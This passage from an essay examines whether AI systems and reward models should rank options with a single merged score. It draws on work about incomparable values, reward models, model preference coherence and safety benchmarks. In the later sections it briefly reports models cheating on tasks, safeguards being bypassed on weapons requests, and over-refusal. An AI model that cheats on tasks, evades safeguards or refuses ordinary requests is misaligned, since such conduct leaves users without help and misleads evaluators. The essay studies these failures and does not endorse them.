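A list of undominated options doesn't distinguish options that someone finds equally good from options they cannot rank. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so both are on the list whether she finds them equally good or cannot rank them. Wang adds that no later step can recover the difference.

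Slightly improving one option settles a choice between equally good options, but it may not settle a choice between unranked options.

Wang proposes scoring the options with an ensemble, or group, of models, building on Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury of permissible rankings. Each model is a weighted sum with its own exact weights, and a unanimity rule combines the results. If every model scores one option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' results conflict, the choice is hard.

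This approach works as Wang intends for the tax codes. Models with equality weights of 0.4 and 0.6 rank the fairness code and the compatibility code differently, even after a slight improvement to the fairness code.

Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, a family of methods for choosing well when the correct weights are uncertain. Robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that a correct set exists, whereas the ensemble uses separate, exact sets and assumes that no single one is correct. For weighted means of two values, using a range or separate sets makes no difference to which codes win unanimously, because the two ends of the range decide that. But a designer who uses robust optimisation can honestly tell the public only that she does not know the right weight, while one who uses the ensemble can say that there isn't one.

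Wang has not tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. He also doubts that it suits decisions that must be made quickly, such as those in driving, algorithmic trading and some uses in healthcare and war. In such cases it can be useful for a machine not to identify hard choices.

These doubts apply much less to norms, since a tax code doesn't have to be chosen within a second. The extra computing is also modest once the simulations are done, because we can reuse each run's equality and fairness grades with different weights. The search is more of a problem, because Montes and Sierra's algorithm picks parents by comparing two codes at a time, and under a unanimity rule many of these comparisons would have no winner. A designer could instead run a separate search for each set of weights and then compare the winners.

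#### An earlier case against fixed utility functions

The idea of giving machines an incomplete ranking predates Wang's paper. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a fixed utility function. His main evidence came from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. Gustaf Arrhenius had proved that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six troubling implications. One is that for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

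Proofs of this kind build a cycle in which each plausible principle requires one world to be better than the next, and the last principle requires the final world to be better than the first. Eckersley proposed breaking the cycle by leaving some comparisons open. He showed that at least two must be open, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. He also considered a version in which the system assigns probabilities to which world is better. In a cycle of n principles, the system must then give at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is at least 25% with four principles.

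Eckersley also considered what a system should do when it cannot tell which action is better. It could, for example, do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look harder for a clearly better action. If it can estimate how likely each action is to be best, it could take the most likely one when that leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He admitted that none of these responses was ideal.

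This is a good argument against complete rankings of populations, but it does not extend directly to tax codes. Montes and Sierra's example contains no cycle, so the theorems are no reason for the legislator to leave the fairness code and the compatibility code unranked. Eckersley thought similar problems were likely for almost any competing objectives, including freedom, knowledge and fairness, but he did not prove this.

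### Where the range ends

A range of weights replaces one exact number with two, its endpoints. If the legislator allows weights from 0.32 to 0.6, the merged-score code wins under all of them. If she allows weights from 0.30 to 0.6, the fairness code wins at the lower end, so no code wins under every weight. She could hardly justify choosing 0.32 over 0.30, so the endpoints seem to have the same false precision as a single weight.

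The problem remains with a range of weights, but it is smaller than with a single weight. Moving a single weight past 0.31 reverses the verdict, so that the worse code becomes the better one, while moving the edge of a range past 0.31 only changes the verdict from "better" to "unranked".

Many ranges also end far from any weight at which the winner changes. The published scores are rounded, so the weight at which the fairness code and the merged-score code tie could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.375. Even in its worst case, the merged-score code wins at every weight from 0.375 to about 0.76. A legislator whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 can therefore allow for rounding and move either end a little without changing the winner.

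Giving the edges a range of their own would only postpone the problem, because the new range would have edges too. It could still be useful to report which verdicts hold in a narrow range and which also hold in a wide one.

With two values and a short list of codes, the designer can publish the rates at which the best code changes, instead of choosing the ends of the range herself. The merged-score code is the best of the four unless one more evader in the poorest fifth is worth a rise of more than 0.22 in the Gini index, or of less than about 0.02. Anyone who accepts the grading functions can check whether her own rate falls between these limits. This is probably the most useful thing a designer could tell readers about these four codes. With five values, the boundaries would be surfaces in a four-dimensional space, and she would have to go back to choosing a range.

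### Learning the weights from behaviour

We might learn where the range should end from data on what people choose. To learn an agent's weights, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn what each value means from pairs of examples, rated by how much better one serves the value than the other. They then use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, to find the weights that best explain what the agent does.

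They tested the second step on two simulated problems. In the first, a firefighter balances professionalism against saving as many people as possible. The method recovered the weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601 for an agent whose weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

The second problem uses a road network based on Shanghai's, where drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the drivers' routes but not always their weights. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights lead to the same routes. The inferred weights also matched the driver's real preferences in only about 95% of comparisons between randomly chosen routes. A designer who used the inferred weights to judge new roads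 or rules could get some comparisons wrong, even though those weights explain the observed behaviour perfectly.

Choices between tax codes would reveal even less. A legislator who picks the merged-score code from the four shows only that her weight is between 0.31 and 0.82, if she has an exact weight. The experiments cannot test whether real people have exact weights, since Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated all the behaviour from agents that did. They acknowledge that a linear sum may not fit every value system and that it is unclear how far their results extend to real data.

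The data would therefore give us a range, but it might be the wrong one. It would contain the weights we cannot rule out, whereas the legislator's range contains the weights she finds acceptable. Observing more choices would usually narrow our range but not hers.

Surveys could offer "I can't rank these" as an answer, but Wang doubts that most people could tell this apart from indifference or uncertainty. A survey might partly address this by asking each question twice, with a small improvement to one option the second time. This would identify people who had found the options equally good, but it would not show whether the others could not rank the options or were merely unsure.

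## Single scores in training and testing language models

Chatbot developers also learn from people's choices. They show raters two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and train a program called a reward model to predict their choices by giving each response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that get high scores. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a single score much as Montes and Sierra's search for a tax code does, but the score comes from thousands of choices instead of a published formula.

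### What a reward measures

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

Raters are predicted to split evenly between two responses with equal rewards. The response with the higher reward is predicted to get 73% of the choices when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

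Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward wouldn't change any prediction. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a single reward therefore doesn't tell us how likely a response is to be correct. The zero point can even differ between requests, because raters compare only responses to the same request.

The unit of reward is also unusual because it measures quality relative to the raters' own inconsistency. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one, in which each response's score includes random noise. The derivation has to assume that the noise has a scale of 1. If the raters became more careful and chose the better response more often, the gaps between scores would therefore grow, even though the responses had not changed.

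*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other limitations. The model does not allow for a rater who finds two responses equally good. It also reduces every kind of quality to one number, so scoring a safe but unhelpful response means trading safety against helpfulness. One remedy the guide lists is to learn separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

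Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately only postpones the trade-off between them if the developer then adds the scores. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One response explains the chemistry in full, and the other gives only a short warning. Raters who judge helpfulness choose the full response 90% of the time, and raters who judge harmlessness choose the short one 75% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the full response's reward is 2.2 higher for helpfulness and 1.1 lower for harmlessness, so its total is 1.1 higher.

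Now suppose the harmlessness raters learn to apply their instructions more consistently and choose the short response 95% of the time. The gap on harmlessness rises to 2.9, and the short response wins by 0.7. Nobody has changed their mind about how much harmlessness matters, but the sum changes as if harmlessness had 2.7 times as much weight.

With the original raters, the full response scores higher overall as long as a point of harmlessness is worth less than two points of helpfulness. We can't tell whether it is from either group's choices, because each group judged only one of the two values. The developer could ask a third group which response is better overall. If 60% of them chose the full response, its overall lead would be 0.4, and a point of harmlessness would be worth about 1.6 points of helpfulness. This derives the weights from trade-offs, as Munda and Nardo recommend for composite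 indices. But the rate may not hold for other requests, and the 60% result could come from two camps with very different rates.

A developer can also set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention rules of this kind as one way to bring several values to bear on a decision. Suppose there are three versions of a chatbot:

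| Version | Average helpfulness reward | Harmful responses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 2 |
| Y | 1.6 | 5 |
| Z | 2.0 | 20 |

If the limit is 5 harmful responses per 1,000, the developer chooses version Y without having to compare the units of the two columns. But the choice still implies a range of exchange rates. If we subtracted a fixed penalty for each harmful response per 1,000 from the helpfulness reward, Y would score highest only with a penalty between about 0.03 and 0.2. With a limit of 4, the developer would choose X, which implies a penalty above 0.2. Training programs can find such a penalty automatically by raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The limit then determines the exchange rate, and people may find it easier to debate a limit of 5 in 1,000 than a penalty of 0.1.

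A limit requires somebody to judge whether a single response is harmful. Rewards learned from comparing pairs of responses don't show this, because they have no fixed zero, and the better of two responses may still be unacceptable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding judgements of single responses against fixed thresholds. In the model it studies, two thresholds are enough to fix the zero and the unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Fixing the harmlessness scale doesn't determine how a unit of harmlessness compares with a unit of helpfulness.

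### The reward hypothesis

The idea that one number can represent any goal is older than chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that some intelligent behaviour requires several rewards that stay separate, and that training a very capable system on a single number creates an unacceptable risk of unethical behaviour.

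In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues asked which goals the hypothesis is true of. They proved that a sum of rewards can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include completeness and transitivity. The fifth is that putting the same step before two possible futures must shrink the difference between them by a factor that doesn't depend on the futures.

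The legislator who allows equality any weight between one and two times that of fairness fails the first condition, so no reward represents her goals. The theorem doesn't show that she is mistaken, because it assumes completeness and gives no reason to think people's goals are complete.

Other goals don't fit because the states leave out relevant information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that rewards for single steps cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless each state includes a record of the promise. A designer can often add such a record, but more information would not help the legislator, who already knows everything relevant about the tax codes.

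More recent work is mostly about where a single reward is good enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept one for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost. They reject it for a general assistant that helps someone over many years in every part of life. Developers of general assistants have nonetheless kept the single number. Wang observes that when developers train a language model on several goals at once, they settle the trade-offs during training, in a reward or loss function that still merges the goals.

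### Whether language models have complete preferences

A language model trained on a complete ranking might come to make choices that follow one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome.

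Larger models chose more consistently. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with a model choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices better.

Mazeika and colleagues then used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between goods. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they calculated that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. This result is disturbing if the model would act on it. But a fitted utility gives an exchange rate between any two goods, just as a merged score ranks any two tax codes, so getting a number doesn't show that the model's preferences follow a stable rate.

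The evidence on completeness is weaker than the evidence on cycles. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively a model chose, which they call a proxy for completeness. This proxy can miss complete preferences, since someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences but does not choose decisively. It can also overstate completeness if someone who must always answer "A" or "B" does so decisively out of habit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models, but also that some of these models did not treat identical investment portfolios alike. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tended to choose the first option on the menu.

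Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern and interpreted it as indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car, and again when they swapped the two. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Counting such cases as an even split also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

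This is good evidence that the habit does not mean the choices are random. It does not show indifference, because a large improvement would settle the choice even if the car and the $3,000 were unranked. A useful test would have been to raise the sum slightly, say to $3,050, and check whether the habit persisted.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to such a test. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's choices are coherent, it should never choose a more attractive version of an outcome less often than a less attractive one.

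Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5% of the seven-step series. The figure ranged from 10.1%, for a model without the later training that turns it into a chatbot, to 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with time to reason. Reasoning raised the figure for all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the middle size scored higher than the largest. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are.

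Ajayi and colleagues use a strict criterion, under which a fall in the win rate from 0.50 to 0.48 is enough to fail a series. The criterion does not test whether options are unranked. If two options are unranked, improving one slightly may leave the win rate unchanged, and a flat series passes. A series fails only when an outcome's win rate falls after the outcome improves, which makes no sense on any view of incomparability or parity. Failures were most common on topics where people disagree most. Without reasoning, 38% of series passed for personal freedom and 40% for religion, compared with 68% for life and species. They suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in the text they learned from.

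### What choices cannot reveal

A forced choice produces an answer even when there is no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these two answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons.

With the extra answers allowed, Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values using only the decisive answers, and this ranking matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than before. For one large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values.

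Many of the "depends" answers probably do not indicate unranked options. Privacy may matter more than truthfulness in some cases and less in others. The two values would then have no general exchange rate, but each case could still have a clear answer.

People's choices are no easier to interpret. Wang gives the example of choosing a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. He may have preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily because he couldn't rank the two, or been unable to rank them at first and then formed a preference by deliberating. A reward model trained on his choice would get the same data in all three cases and give Lisbon the higher reward.

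Wang also argues that a model's uncertainty cannot reveal hard choices. If a language model gives two answers nearly equal probabilities, the options may be unranked or equally good, or the model may lack information. He concludes that studying behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish these possibilities.

That seems right for single choices, but we can learn a little more from repeated ones. Suppose raters choose an improved version of a response over the original 95% of the time, and split evenly between the original and a very different third response.

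| Comparison | Bradley-Terry prediction | What we might see if the responses are unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Improved against original | 95% to 5% | 95% to 5% |
| Original against third | 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Improved against third | 95% to 5% | About 50% to 50% |

In the Bradley-Terry model, the original and the third response have the same reward, so the improved response must beat both equally often. No assignment of rewards fits the last column, which is the small improvement argument in statistical form. Any model that gives each option one score plus independent noise from the same distribution has a similar constraint. If the first option beats the second more than half the time, and the second beats the third at least half the time, then the first must beat the third at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

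Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open-weight models. In one task, the models had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all the cases they tested, the violations were too large to come from noise around a single ranking.

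Their explanation resembles Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury. They suppose that a model contains several consistent rankings, and that different answers may come from different rankings. This assumption often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, they estimated between one and five effective rankings, depending on the model. They warn that a combined ranking can look stable even though different users get answers based on different rankings.

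However, the violations also appeared when the models compared the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. These comparisons have correct answers, so incommensurable values cannot be the cause there. A violation shows that one score with simple noise does not fit, but we would need further evidence to conclude that the options are unranked.

Language models also have trouble when a person's known preferences don't settle a choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Sometimes the ranking didn't determine the answer, because neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item. In those cases, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that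 was its only item and the other bundle had 20, and they seldom said that this was an assumption. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer often helped, but it led one model to give that answer even when the ranking did settle the question. The four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Safety indices and behavioural audits

The companies and institutes that test finished models also merge scores. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a model does well if it refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. The index merges the results of four public tests and one that the firm designed, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks.

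It makes sense to measure both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would get full marks on the first measure. But combining the two rates into one score requires deciding how much each counts. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, 92.5 to 89. The first scores higher if refusing harmful requests counts more than about 1.9 times as much as answering harmless ones. A company that makes a homework helper for children and one that makes a tool for chemists could reasonably disagree about the weights, so both should look at the two rates before the combined score.

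The AI company Anthropic tests its Claude models with an automated behavioural audit. According to an outside summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, one model plays out simulated scenarios with the model being tested, and another grades that model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, including safety, honesty and character. For each model, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

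Anthropic uses the results to compare whole models. In one report, it calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and says that it surpassed three earlier models on "a variety of" scores. In another, it describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on "overall misaligned behavior". We could call a model the most aligned without any weights if it did better than its predecessors on every dimension, but if it did worse on a few, the claim would depend on how much each dimension counts. Readers can check such a claim only if they see the dimensions separately. Anthropic discusses some of them separately, in sections on cooperation with misuse, inappropriate uncooperative behaviour and misleading users.

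Two other organisations present each part of their evidence separately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence (fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and explains the limits of each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each model's results benchmark by benchmark. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and it reports that the model cheated on an ordinary task in 8.0% of runs.

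These figures are easier to interpret than a grade, because a rate of 0% means that the failure never happened in the tests. But they have no common unit, and adding them would treat cheating on a task as being as bad as helping somebody make a chemical weapon. The 8.0% is already an average over 25 scenarios, so it weights cheating equally in all of them.

Averages across benchmarks can also contain weights that nobody chose. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. If, for example, five of the eight benchmarks mainly measured strict refusal, an average would give it five times the weight of a factor that only one benchmark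 measured. Reporting three scores instead of eight would remove much of the duplication, but these three factors may not be the things that matter most, because a fault that all models share cannot explain differences between them.

### Principles in words

Perhaps developers could avoid exchange rates between values by writing their values down in words. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Written principles need no scale, and they can allow the right balance to differ between a question about cleaning products and one about nerve gas. Developers can also write a principle under which the model explains a hard choice to the user instead of making it.

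Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states the conflict without resolving it. The model still has to decide which principle takes priority in each case, and the principles don't determine the answer. Training therefore produces an unstated weighting, which Spizzirri thinks is worse than an explicit one because it is inside the network, where even the designers cannot read it.

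Some evidence supports the first part of this reply. Mahajan and colleagues describe research in which Zhang and colleagues tested language models in scenarios where the principles of a written specification conflicted. Even models trained on the same specification disagreed about what to do, and high disagreement was a strong sign that the specification was contradictory or ambiguous.

A specification could rank its principles, but a ranking has the same weakness as in the airport example. Putting harmlessness above helpfulness doesn't determine whether a tiny risk of harm outweighs a great deal of help. If it always does, the model will refuse to discuss kitchen knives. If it doesn't, the model needs a way to judge how much harm is too much. The specification can include examples, and a model may generalise from them sensibly, but the examples then serve as an exchange rate between harm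 and help.

Spizzirri's broader argument seems too strong. He reasons that if values have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin held, then no complete ordering of outcomes exists. Chang's parking ticket example shows that this doesn't follow, because we can sometimes rank options whose values have no common unit. Spizzirri also says that a system choosing between undominated options, those no worse than any other, must use a hidden weighting, ask a person every time, or choose arbitrarily and so give up its claim to be aligned. But a system that chooses arbitrarily among these options still rules out all the worse ones, as Sen's rule does, which is a substantial part of what we want from it.

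In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object instead that plain text lacks the structure for reasoning reliably about values. For example, an automated moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one. The researchers propose richer models that record why people hold their values, though they admit that this work is still mostly theoretical.

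### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be aligned with norms suited to its social role instead of with preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. They argue that developers already do something like this, because raters who compare two responses for harmlessness judge how well each meets a standard rather than report what they personally want.

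When a user faces a choice between options she can't rank, such as staying in a democracy and risking poverty or moving to a rich country without political freedom, a good general assistant arguably helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her, without pretending to know which is better. This fits Chang's proposal to return hard choices to people, but it avoids one of Wang's objections to that proposal, because the user is already there and expects a conversation.

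Wang answers that the norms of a role can conflict too, and that some of these conflicts will be hard choices. He adds that preference data are plentiful, whereas working out norms relies more on experts and so may be less democratic. His first point applies most clearly when the assistant has to act. If a user asks for information that will probably help her but might help somebody else cause harm, a good assistant cannot leave the decision to her, because the risk falls on other people. It has to answer, refuse or answer in part, and each option strikes some balance between helping her and protecting them. Role norms can still narrow the problem. A pharmacist, a teacher and a librarian would handle the request differently, and people may agree more easily on what a pharmacist should do than on how much help is worth how much harm in general.
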